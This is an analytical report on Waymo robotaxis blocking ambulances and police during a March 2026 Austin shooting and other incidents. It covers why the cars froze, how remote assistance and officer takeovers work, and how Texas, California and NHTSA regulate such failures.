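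The CNN investigation is good evidence that these problems occur in many places and take many forms, but poor evidence of how often they occur. Reporters who search for incidents will find more of them as a company grows and as more people film its cars, and the "hundreds" of incidents must be compared with more than 14 million trips in 2025 alone. Waymo is correct that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its rides, but so few rides go near a major emergency that this would be true even if the cars failed at every one.

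The share of Waymos that get stuck when they come close to a large police or fire operation is a better measure than the number of failures per ride. On 1 March, at least five got stuck within three blocks of Buford's. Waymo knows how many others passed through the area that night, and it could produce the same figure for every emergency that led a city to send it an alert. A failure rate of one in 100 near such scenes would be tolerable for now, but one in five would be a good reason to keep the cars well away.

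### How common the problem is

Waymo's cars have repeatedly obstructed first responders in several cities over at least a year, so the Austin failure was not isolated. There is little good evidence that the problem is getting worse. Reports per mile in Austin appear to have fallen by between nearly 50% and 70%, and Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. But a new software release can make the cars worse at a particular task even while their overall record improves, as happened with school buses.

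The number of delayed ambulances in Austin is still unknown, but the dashboard helps estimate it. At the pace of early 2026, the city would receive about 80 reports a year. Under the unfavorable assumptions used earlier, 24 delayed ambulances a year would cancel out the serious injuries that Waymo's safer driving prevents. That would be nearly a third of all reports, which is implausible because the reports also include near misses, stalled cars and ignored hand signals.

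That is reassuring only if ambulance crews report most of the delays. If they report one in ten, roughly the share of collisions that reached the city in 2024, two or three reports a year would be enough to indicate about 24 delays. Crews have more reason to report a blocked ambulance than a resident has to report a scratched bumper, so the true number of delays is probably well below 24. ATCEMS could find out by asking every crew to log each time a stopped vehicle holds them up, whether or not it has a driver. The log would also provide figures for human drivers, which nobody has now.

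## Why the cars did not clear the way, and who should move them

Waymo relies on a series of safeguards to keep its cars out of an ambulance's way. An avoidance zone should keep them out of the emergency area. A car that is already there should detect the siren and flashing lights and give way, and it should follow the hand signals of an officer directing traffic. If the software can't handle the situation, it should request remote assistance. If that fails, someone has to get in and drive the car.

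The robotaxi on Nueces Street blocked the road until a police officer drove it out of the way. The cars at Sixth and Guadalupe moved only after responders reached remote assistance. Waymo gave officials a confidential account of the night, so outsiders have to infer much of what the software was doing from Waymo's published procedures and witness accounts.

### Keeping the cars out

Before a company can draw an avoidance zone, somebody has to notice the emergency, tell the company, and judge how large an area to close. Police Lieutenant William White described Austin's alerts in a May 2025 interview for the Police Executive Research Forum's *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025). He said the city's dispatch system automatically emailed the AV companies whenever there was a critical fire, but that this "wasn't practical" for police calls because they change so quickly. He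 told the companies to watch a feed of critical incidents on X instead, and sent them keywords to flag, including "active shooter".

If Austin still worked this way in March 2026, that would help explain why the zone around Buford's was late and too small. The shooting would not have triggered the automatic email, so someone at Waymo would have had to spot a post at two in the morning and guess how far the scene extended. But the city may have changed its procedure by then. Council Member Paige Ellis said dispatchers told the companies to stay clear, which suggests more direct contact.

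San Francisco asks dispatchers to request a zone whenever they reroute buses, which is a better trigger than the type of call. Nicole Jones, a deputy police chief there, told PERF that one shooting may close a whole block and another may not. Dispatchers have to decide about the buses anyway, and a rerouted bus is good evidence that a street is closed.

A zone also does little about cars already inside it, which have to park or drive out through streets that ambulances are using. Neither Waymo nor the city has publicly said what the company told those cars to do on 1 March.

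### Giving way by stopping

According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), its cars use sensors to recognize emergency vehicles by their appearance, sirens and lights. A car should "yield as appropriate" to these vehicles whether they are moving or parked, and whichever way they are heading. When one comes up behind with its lights flashing, the car should pull over and stop where it finds a safe place.

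Human drivers learn much the same rule, which is to get out of the path and then stay still. Staying still helps because the ambulance driver can predict where the car will be. But a car that stops halfway through a U-turn blocks the path. The ambulance then waits for the car to move while the car waits for the ambulance to pass, a situation programmers call a deadlock.

To clear the way, the Waymo would have had to finish its turn or back up, with people on foot around it and an ambulance close by. Software that compares paths mainly by their risk of collision will rate either move as worse than standing still. The car will move only if the software also counts the harm of blocking an ambulance, and gives it enough weight to justify a small risk of bumping someone at walking speed. In the video, the car edged forward and stopped again, which fits software that rated moving and standing still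 about equally. Axios described the car as "stuck thinking" between two goals. Waymo's logs could confirm this, but the company has not published them.

Waymo's software needs to detect when the car itself is the obstruction. Making the cars readier to move would not be enough. Waymo had already given them features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, and in its school-bus recall it blamed those features for cars driving on after correctly stopping. Detecting an obstruction is a narrower task and fairly tractable, because the software already tracks the car's position to within a few centimeters and predicts where other vehicles are going. It could check whether the two overlap before keeping the car where it is.

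### Why hand signals are hard

According to the Waymo guide, the cars should also "respond to customary first responders instructions." But White told PERF that Waymo's cars responded inconsistently to officers directing traffic, especially mounted officers. Jones said that in San Francisco a Waymo had stopped for a motorcycle officer at an intersection, then driven around him into a lane reserved for a motorcade.

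A traffic light is easy for software to read because it has a fixed place on the map, shows one of a few colors, and controls a known lane. To read a hand signal, the software has to pick one person out of a crowd, often in the dark, and determine whether that person has any authority. It also has to work out whether the gesture is meant for this car or the one beside it, and what the gesture means, though officers' gestures vary. Then it has to follow this uncertain reading over a light that it can detect almost perfectly.

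Some mistakes are also worse than others. A car that ignores an officer causes a delay, but one that mistakes a bystander's wave for an officer's and runs a red light could kill someone. If the software were right 95% of the times it read a signal as "go", a car that always acted on that reading would wrongly enter the intersection once in every 20 attempts. A cautious engineer would make the car wait until it was more certain, which would produce the bias White described to the council, with cars obeying the lights more than the officers.

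This explains White's complaint better than it explains the cars at Guadalupe. The Austin Chronicle reported that the light there cycled several times. The cars should have had a green light at some point and still didn't go, so something other than a red light was holding them.

The Waymos may have stopped because of the rule about giving way. Ambulances were waiting behind them, presumably with their lights flashing, and under Waymo's guide a car in that position should pull over and stop. With no room to pull over, it might have just stopped. If so, both obstructions that night were the same kind of deadlock, and the officers' signals should have ended the second one. People or fire engines in the road ahead could also have stopped the cars. Waymo should know which it was. It has since recalled its software over a related fault with hand signals.

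Austin should ask for the logs and footage from 1 March as well as Waymo's summary of them, because White has given a reason not to rely on the company's word alone. He told PERF that Waymo had never shown Austin police any video. In at least one dispute, Waymo said it had checked its footage and the car had operated within its parameters, but White then found an officer's body-camera video in which, he said, the car was breaking the law.

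### Koopman's argument about novel situations

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, thinks the problem is more fundamental than any one rule. He told Axios that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation with high uncertainty," and that machine learning is at its worst in such situations.

Machine learning works by generalizing from examples, so it does best when a new scene resembles old ones. A half-finished U-turn in front of an ambulance, among people fleeing a shooting, has few close matches in the examples. The software can't confidently predict what anyone will do next, so a car designed to be cautious stops. A person who has never seen such a scene can still work out that the ambulance needs to get through and the car should move out of its way.

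Very little about this situation was novel. In a July letter to autonomous-vehicle companies, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Ambulances, crowds and blocked streets are ordinary on a weekend night in a large city. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, and the company can simulate or stage any situation they have not encountered.

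Morrison is right about the separate elements, but their combinations are harder to prepare for. Five features of a scene that can each vary in ten ways produce 100,000 different scenes. Waymo cannot rehearse them all, but it doesn't need to, because the right response to most of them is to leave the ambulance's path. Koopman's argument explains well why the car froze, but it is a weaker defense of Waymo, which had every reason to expect its cars to freeze sometimes and could have prepared a simple fallback.

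### Help that cannot drive

Remote assistance agents are supposed to supply the human judgment that the software lacks, but they don't watch the cars, as Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains. They wait in a pool until a car sends a question, and the software can use or reject their answer.

Other companies have similar arrangements. Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the agents who help Aurora's driverless trucks can only offer information or advice. If nobody answers, the truck should still make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter to Markey, dated 17 February 2026, describes a comparable fallback if a car loses its connection. The letter also says the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies.

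This arrangement is weak because the car has to detect that it needs help. If it wrongly determines that it is yielding to an ambulance, nothing prompts it to contact an agent, and the people shouting at it on Nueces Street had no way to request help for it. Whether the car contacted an agent anyway is still not public.

Waymo has one tool for moving a car remotely. A specially trained agent can prompt a car that has stopped on a high-speed road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with its steering at a fixed angle. As of February, nobody had used it outside training, according to Waymo's letter. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, noted that Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph.

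A similar tool for city streets might have helped on 1 March. At 2 mph, a Jaguar moves its own length in about five seconds, while the officer needed about a minute and a half to contact Waymo, get in and drive away. Moving a car remotely through a crowd would be risky if the agent could rely only on the cameras. The risk would be much smaller with an officer beside the car to keep people away, and the officer would not have to learn the controls.

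### How an officer takes over

The Waymo guide gives the procedure for a manual takeover:

1. The officer contacts Waymo by scanning the QR code on a front side window or calling a hotline. An officer already inside can press a "disengage" button on the steering wheel, which starts a call.
2. The officer gives a name and agency, and on the hotline also identifies the car by its license plate or location.
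3. Waymo's staff unlock the doors if necessary, may ask for proof of identity, and authorize manual mode.
4. The officer tries to change gear. If the gear changes, the automation is off and the officer can drive.

An officer needs permission to drive a Waymo but not to stop one. Opening a door, for example, quickly immobilizes the car because the software will not drive while a door is open. That's useful at a traffic stop or after a crash, but an ambulance crew needs the car to move. A bystander trying to help by opening a door on Nueces Street would have kept the car from leaving by itself.

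Waymo has good reason to check who is asking to take over a car, since otherwise anyone could steal one by pressing a button. But the check makes every takeover depend on someone answering a call. Axios (2026) reported that Captain Matt McElearney of the Austin Fire Department wants rules that give first responders more authority to take control. A credential issued to each fire engine and patrol car could preserve the security check without requiring a call. For now, the guide permits responders who can't reach Waymo in an emergency to move the car by other "appropriate means", which could include pushing it aside with a fire engine, but warns that this will probably damage the car's sensors.

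At a minute and a half per car, one officer following the procedure would need seven and a half minutes to move the five Waymos that may have been at Guadalupe. Several officers could do it faster if Waymo had enough staff to take their calls at the same time.

Training helps, and Waymo's *First Responders* reports that the company has trained more than 35,000 people from over 150 agencies in person. White told PERF that the companies were good about offering sessions, but that Austin's police were too short-staffed to attend easily. Jones worried that as more companies arrived, her officers would not be able to remember a separate set of instructions for each, especially if there were 50 of them.

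Zoox's robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, so an officer who reached one on Nueces Street would have had no way to drive it. They can travel equally well in either direction, which gives them less need to make U-turns, but that does not help when one stops for some other reason. McElearney told Axios in April that Austin's working group had said it needed some way to get the cars off the road, and was still waiting to see what Zoox would offer. Cities should settle how to move such cars before they carry passengers, because a company can't easily add a steering wheel afterward.

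### When too many cars ask at once

Waymo averages one remote agent for every 43 cars, but fewer are available for emergencies. Calls from police and firefighters go to the Event Response Team, a more experienced group that works only in the United States. About half of the 70 agents are in the Philippines, so the team can have no more than about 35 people on duty, or one for every 86 cars.

The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 shows how this arrangement can fail. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and darkened traffic lights. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that they got through more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a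 backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds and Waymo had 70 agents that day, its figure from two months later, the agents could answer 140 requests a minute. That would be enough for 3,000 cars if each sent a request less than about once every 21 minutes. If 1,500 cars sent requests at once, the last would wait nearly 11 minutes.

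Even a modest overload gets worse with time. If 170 requests arrived each minute, the backlog would grow by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take more than six minutes to reach an agent. The waiting cars would also block other cars, which would then need help too.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specializes in automated vehicles, considered three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo published its explanation. The power cut might have taken down the wireless network, the cars might have rejected every suggestion from agents, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account points to the third cause, or at least to a shortage of agents. Smith also observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents would have had to free them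 in the right order.

Smith also raised a more basic objection. Engineers classify a car as "level 4" if it can reach a safe state without human help when something goes wrong. A car that stops in a live traffic lane and waits for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, which covers systems that still need a person to fall back on. By that standard, the car on Nueces Street also fell short of level 4.

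The blackout did more harm to emergency services than the events in Austin did. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three Waymos got in their way. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The authority did not say whether the ambulance was carrying a patient or, if so, what happened to them. Still, a city that counted only blocked ambulances would treat a 40-minute delay the same as a four-minute one.

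The long wait on Waymo's hotline seems to have had the same cause. SFCTA reported that Waymo told the city's supervisors the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to first responders. A dispatcher trying to clear a road should never have to wait because staff are helping a car at a dark traffic light. Reserving staff for the hotline would prevent that at little cost.

Hiring more agents would not solve the larger problem. To answer 1,500 simultaneous requests within a minute, at 30 seconds each, Waymo would need 750 agents, more than ten times as many as it had. It makes more sense to reduce the number of requests. Waymo said it was giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This means less human checking, so the company should measure whether those crossings remain as safe. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives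 declined to give the ratio of agents to cars or say when the company would have more capacity.

Overload probably doesn't explain what happened in Austin. Only a handful of cars are known to have been stuck, and the officer on Nueces Street got into the car about half a minute after scanning the code. Overload would be more likely in a flood or a citywide power cut, because cars would be stopping all over Austin while its police and firefighters were already stretched.

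### What Senator Markey found

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies about their remote staff. His office reported that none of them would disclose how often agents help their cars. It also found that Waymo was the only company with agents overseas, and the only one with a substantial share of agents who had no US driver's license. Signal delay between car and agent varied widely among the companies. Every company said its software would ignore dangerous advice, but a Waymo had passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer.

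Waymo's refusal to disclose how often its cars need help is the most important of these. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out how large an emergency would overwhelm its agents. Waymo told Markey that its cars now make fewer requests per mile, so the figure might well make the company look good.

The school-bus case also matters because Waymo presents the software's ability to reject bad advice as a basic protection. But the agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan, so the error is not evidence against the staff in the Philippines. The license finding deserves more weight because those agents hold Philippine licenses, although Waymo says it trains them in local American road rules.

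The finding about signal delays is the weakest. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from the United States and 250 from abroad. Markey's office cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds could be dangerous, but that research concerned remote driving, where a person steers in real time. Waymo's agents take seconds to read a question and answer it, so another tenth of a second makes little difference.

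Changing Lanes, a newsletter about transportation, argued that remote assistance was neither new nor a scandal. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) partly agreed, writing that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. For Austin, where agents work matters less than what they can do. The team that handles calls from police works entirely in the United States, and it still needed an officer to drive the car.

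### Whose job it is

The technology news site TechCrunch published an investigation on 25 March 2026 that identified at least six emergencies in which police officers or firefighters had to drive a Waymo themselves. The Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026) describes several of them. It is an automated summary and misdates the Austin shooting by a day.

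In August 2025, a grass fire closed Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, and the highway patrol had drivers reverse along the freeway. A Waymo couldn't, so one of the company's remote workers called 911, and an officer spent about 30 minutes moving the car to a parking lot. In February 2026, a Waymo drove into an active crime scene in Atlanta, and a first responder had to disengage it. In March, an officer in Nashville drove another Waymo out of an intersection.

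Six cases are few for a company that gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week. But TechCrunch found them through public records, interviews and body-camera footage, so the true number is probably higher. EMS1's *Survey asks EMS, fire and police* (2026) describes a University of California, Berkeley survey of ambulance crews, firefighters and police that may give a better idea of how often responders have to deal with the cars.

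Waymo says it lets responders move its cars because they asked to be able to. In *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, Landymore reports that a company spokesperson said Waymo did not want this to become the default and preferred its cars to leave the road by themselves. When an ambulance is waiting, though, the nearest capable person should move the car, because that is faster. An officer was already close to the car on Nueces Street, and a Waymo employee coming from elsewhere in the city would have taken much longer.

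This settles who should act in the first minute or two, but not who should bear the cost. Smith argues that first responders in Austin and San Francisco are in effect subsidizing the development and operation of the cars. When others take on the responsibility, the company loses much of its incentive to act, he said in Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Waymo has other reasons to fix the problem, including bad publicity and lost rides, but it pays nothing for an officer's time. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives accepted at the San Francisco hearing that there was too much reliance on first responders.

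Sleeping passengers may take up more of that time than stuck cars. When a rider doesn't respond at the end of a trip, Waymo's staff talk through the car's speakers and look through its interior cameras. If they get no reaction, they often have to call 911. Austin received 99 of these "sleeper" calls in Waymo's first nine months there, Commander Roger Patterson of ATCEMS told the council in April. Dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack if Waymo's staff can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. Only about 3% of the riders needed to go to the hospital, Transport Topics reported.

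These calls affect the estimate of whether Waymo saves first responders time overall. Its cars drove roughly nine million miles in Austin in those nine months, so there were about 11 calls per million miles. At 20 million miles a year, that would be 220 calls, or 110 if Waymo's claim to have more than halved its emergency calls about passengers holds in Austin. If each of those 110 calls occupied an ambulance and a fire engine for 20 minutes, they would take up about 73 hours of crew time a year. Preventing crashes might save 20 to 55 hours, on similarly rough assumptions. Waymo may therefore use more emergency crew time than it saves, even without counting the time lost to stuck cars.

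About three of those 99 riders did need a hospital, so Waymo can't stop calling 911 altogether. But some new cars have radar that can detect the breathing of a child left in the back seat, and Waymo's staff could use a similar sensor to identify riders who were probably just asleep. They could then send one of the company's roadside workers to those riders and call 911 only for the rest.

On busy weekend nights, Waymo could post some of the same roadside workers beside the police, fire and ambulance units that wait around Sixth Street. Two people working six hours on two nights a week, at an assumed $40 an hour, would cost about $50,000 a year. They could wake sleeping riders, and on 1 March they could have started moving the cars at Guadalupe while firefighters and police did other work. An officer would still sometimes be closer and take over the car instead. If Waymo paid the city each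 time that happened, it would have a direct financial reason to make it rare.

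## Who can require Waymo to change

The city of Austin cannot order Waymo to draw larger avoidance zones, answer its hotline faster or change its software. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend the company's permission to operate in the state, and NHTSA can make it fix a safety defect nationwide. Neither appears to have penalized Waymo for what happened on the night of 1 March 2026. Regulators acted on related problems later in the year, mostly for reasons that had little to do with Austin.

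### The 2017 law against city rules

The Texas legislature took the power to regulate automated vehicles away from cities in 2017 with Senate Bill 2205. Under the law, as quoted on the City of Austin's website, cities and state agencies "may not impose a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of automated vehicles. Cities have traditionally controlled taxi companies through franchises, a kind of license, so the law prevents them from using that method as well as from making direct rules about driving.

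Supporters argued that developers needed "regulatory certainty" to test their cars on Texas roads, according to an analysis by the Texas House Research Organization, which studies bills for state representatives. A robotaxi can cross several city limits in an afternoon, and a company that faced different rules in each city might have tested its cars in another state. The argument was stronger in 2017, when no company ran a commercial robotaxi service in the United States and cities had little evidence on which to base rules.

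The law also barred state agencies from regulating the cars and made its own short list of provisions the only rules for driverless vehicles, with exceptions such as insurance and a driver's duties after an accident. Texas had a single standard and no regulator that could adjust it. This was still largely true when Waymo opened its Austin service in March 2025.

Austin kept its ordinary police powers. Officers can ticket a Waymo, and they can close a street to all traffic, including robotaxis. The city cannot require a company to keep its cars out of a 1,000-foot circle that stays open to other drivers. Its alerts to the companies are requests, so Waymo broke no city rule if its zone on 1 March was late or too small.

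### Permission from the state

In 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which gave state agencies some power over automated vehicles. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but the state did not enforce its main requirement until 28 May 2026. Since then, companies have needed a state authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially in these vehicles. The shooting happened between the two dates, when Waymo did not yet need an authorization, so the state had none to suspend.

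Texas DMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026) lists what a company must certify to get authorization, which has no fee. The company's vehicles must obey traffic law, carry a recording device, comply with federal law, and have a title, registration and insurance. They must also be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" if the system fails, which usually means coming to a safe stop. The company must also certify that the Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police agency, has received its plan for dealing with first responders.

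The car on Nueces Street could probably have met nearly all of these conditions while blocking the ambulance. Only the promise to obey traffic law clearly applies to what it did, since Texas drivers have to give way to an ambulance using its lights and siren.

Requiring an emergency plan would not have made a difference either, because Waymo already had one. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists Waymo's plan among those the agency held on 27 February, two days before the shooting. The new condition is that the agency has received a plan, and the Texas DMV's announcement does not mention any test of whether the plan works.

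The Austin shooting cannot have prompted the Texas law, which the legislature passed in 2025. In June, EMS1 summarized the Texas rules as "following incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders", which implies a link to cases like Austin's. Texas DMV did not mention the Austin case in its April announcement or in its 2 June news release, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

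Waymo almost certainly has its authorization. Companies list their vehicles under an authorization, and on the day enforcement began, Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) found 577 Waymo vehicles on the state's website, compared with 42 for Tesla. Waymo has also kept carrying passengers in Austin since that day. It had about 300 cars in the city a month before enforcement began, so roughly half of its Texas fleet was probably there.

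### When Texas can suspend a company

The Texas DMV can revoke a company's authorization or restrict how the company operates, according to its *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The department may act only if it determines that a vehicle is operating in a way that could result in serious bodily injury, according to its handout for police, *SB 2807 LE Handout*. Texas criminal law defines that as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death, or that causes death, serious permanent disfigurement or a lasting loss of function.

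It is debatable whether blocking an ambulance meets this test. The word "could" helps the city because the department would not have to show that any patient got worse, so ATCEMS' finding of no harm would not settle the question. Waymo could reply that the gunman caused the injuries on 1 March, and that the legislature was thinking of cars that might hit someone. I think the city has the better argument on the ordinary meaning of the words, since keeping an ambulance from someone who is bleeding heavily could easily result in their death.

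The state does not appear to have tested this. It could now do so, because since June anyone, including the police, has been able to file a safety complaint about a commercial automated vehicle on the department's website. If an automated car blocked an ambulance again and Austin's first responders filed a complaint, the department's response would show how it interprets its powers.

The Austin Chronicle reported in the spring that the Texas Senate's transportation committee planned a July 2026 hearing on how the new rules were working, including their effect on traffic safety. The description of the hearing did not mention the March obstructions. It is unclear what the hearing produced. It could have led to recommendations at most, because the legislature's next regular session begins on 12 January 2027.

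### What California requires

California has gone much further. Its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, the day before the hearing by Austin's council committees. The department's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out duties toward first responders that began on 1 July.

| Subject | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Calls from first responders | Staff must answer within 30 seconds, by phone or through the car | No time limit among the authorization requirements |
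| Avoidance zones | The company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of an official's message | Voluntary |
| Stuck cars | Remote staff must be able to immobilize the car, let a responder move it, or make it move as directed | Left to the company's emergency plan |
| Limits on a company | The state can cut its fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car | The state can restrict, suspend or revoke, if a car's operation could cause serious bodily injury |

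California's two-minute rule addresses the failure in Austin most directly. The car blocked the ambulance at about 2:06, so under that rule an official who sent a message by about 2:04 could have expected Waymo to redirect the car before it got stuck. The official would also have decided which area to close and for how long, so Waymo could not have drawn a smaller zone than the city wanted.

The rule still depends on someone sending the message in the first minutes of a shooting. It also gives the company two minutes to tell its cars to leave, but a car hemmed in by a crowd and an ambulance would stay where it was.

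The other duties would have made less difference on Nueces Street, because the officer seems to have reached Waymo in about 30 seconds and Waymo already lets first responders drive its cars. These duties matter more on a night like the San Francisco blackout, when waits on the hotline were long.

California also requires companies to report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane. The reports must include many of the facts that Austin lacks: how long the car was there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars from the same company stopped at once. But the requirement covers only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive away, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It would have covered the car on Nueces Street. It might not have covered the cars at Sixth and Guadalupe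 if they drove themselves away with advice from remote assistance, even though they probably caused the more serious obstruction.

California's rules were not a response to the Austin shooting. The Assembly's paper traces the emergency duties to a 2024 state law, AB 1777, which legislators passed after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. In April, California adopted the version of the rules it had published in February, before the shooting.

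Since July, California rules have required Waymo to connect a city's alerts to its systems within 30 business days of an official's request, which the company would not promise San Francisco in March. Waymo could probably extend the system it built for California to Austin at modest cost.

California's enforcement has gaps too. Police there can now issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty, according to the Assembly's paper. Violating an avoidance zone could be more serious. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says it may lead to permit restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances.

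The rules did not satisfy San Francisco either. In late July, DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that traffic jams on 4 July and the earlier failures during the blackout had drawn public scrutiny to the cars. The jams came only three days after the emergency duties began, so they are weak evidence about whether those duties work.

### NHTSA's letter of 8 July

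NHTSA is the only regulator that could require Waymo to fix a defect in every city at once. On 8 July, it wrote to developers of driverless vehicles that it had found "a clear pattern" of such cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Jonathan Morrison rejected the argument that these incidents are edge cases and told the companies to put their resources into fixing the problem immediately.

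The letter doesn't name any company or city. It refers to the Austin case only indirectly, if at all, by including blocked ambulances among its examples. The Austin case was probably one of several reasons for the letter, since officials from both Austin and San Francisco had complained to NHTSA in March, and the Dallas explosion happened only weeks before the letter.

Morrison pointed out that human drivers who get in the way of emergency crews face fines and even jail. He set no penalty for the companies and no standard for their cars. He also called the problem a "functional insufficiency" rather than a safety defect, the legal finding that would let NHTSA order a recall. But he warned that the agency would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to deal with significant safety concerns.

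According to the letter, the companies would present their solutions at meetings by the end of July. It is unclear what Waymo or anyone else proposed. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), an article for the law firm Holland & Knight, describes NHTSA's next public step, a package of measures on 30 July. The agency opened a public docket to collect comments on new guidance that would cover emergency responders, remote assistance and what companies should do after a crash.

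The guidance could be useful, but it is a modest result. Companies do not have to follow it, and the idea did not come from the meetings, since NHTSA had already started drafting the guidance when it sent the letter. The agency also began a three-year, $5 million project with an industry standards group to develop a national performance standard for the cars. A standard could eventually bind the companies, though probably not for years.

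In the same package, NHTSA allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years. The approval came three weeks after the agency told the industry to stay out of first responders' way. Responders will find these cars harder to move because an officer cannot drive them. Fischer mentions a new oversight structure for the cars but no condition about moving them when they get stuck.

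### The November recalls

Waymo filed two software recalls on 19 November 2026. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns manual traffic control, the problem Austin police had described to the council, but it fixes a different fault from the one in Austin's complaint.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, reported that the recall came after a collision. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked the officer from view. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) reported NHTSA's description of the defect: a car that has stopped for an officer's signal may not stay stopped, and may enter the intersection without permission. Together, these accounts suggest that the car stopped correctly, lost sight of the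 officer and drove on as if the instruction had ended. Neither account gives the place or date of the collision or mentions Austin.

The cars at Sixth and Guadalupe had the opposite fault. They failed to act on an instruction to move, and software that remembers an instruction to stop will not fix that. If Waymo made the cars more cautious around officers in general, the problem could get worse. Austin should therefore not treat the recall as evidence that its problem is solved.

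As with the school buses, Waymo finished the repair before the recall began. The defect affects software older than an update of 17 September, and Waymo completed the fix on 6 November. It probably spent the roughly seven weeks between those dates installing the update across its fleet.

Rivers and Jiemian both give the correct number of recalled vehicles, 4,488. The Machine Record's news digest, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, cites one report of 3,871, which matches the fleet Waymo recalled in June over a risk of driving into construction zones. Someone probably carried over the old number from that recall, which Miller (2026) covered in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Each of the two November recalls covers the whole fleet, so adding them together would count every car twice.

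#### California's freeway ban

Waymo's cars still went places they should not have been after the June recall. Waymo's November filing lists eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to drive around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Hogan says officers do this by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, which most drivers understand without knowing any rule about it.

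California's regulator called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Under the April rules, the regulator can restrict a company immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Before those rules, its only formal option was to suspend or revoke the whole permit. So in August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews, it had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

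The ban is the clearest example in 2026 of a regulator making Waymo change, though it had nothing to do with Austin. The state acted even though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. On 18 November, nine days after the last incidents on its list, Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide, including in Texas. California's regulator has no authority in Austin, but it affected how Waymo operates there more visibly than any Texas agency had.

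### City control or uniform rules

Austin's lack of authority over robotaxis is normal. Pickar (2026) reported in *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* that more than 16 states have passed laws that override city rules on these cars. At the end of July, none of the 12 American cities with robotaxis could regulate them. In San Francisco, one of the 12, Mayor Daniel Lurie had to contact Waymo's chief executive personally during the blackout to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

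The usual argument for uniform rules is that companies cannot follow different rules in every city. Texas Policy Research praised a related Texas bill in 2025 for preventing "patchwork local ordinances". The cars run the same software everywhere, and testing a special version for each city would take engineers away from other safety work. Cities also rarely employ people who can judge whether driving software is safe.

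Portland, Oregon, shows another reason companies fear city control. Its council is rewriting its rules before Waymo starts service there, and members have discussed data sharing, limits on fleet size, and fees to retrain human drivers who lose their jobs. One councilor, Sameer Kanal, wants to require a human driver in every vehicle, which would ban robotaxis. If Waymo's cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, as the evidence suggests, a city that banned them would probably have more road injuries.

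The case for city control is that Austin's police and ambulance crews have to work around a stuck car, and they know where an emergency is and which streets they need. A state office that reviews complaints weeks later cannot help while the emergency is happening. Residents can also vote out a council member who handles the problem badly, but few Texans choose a governor or legislator because of robotaxis.

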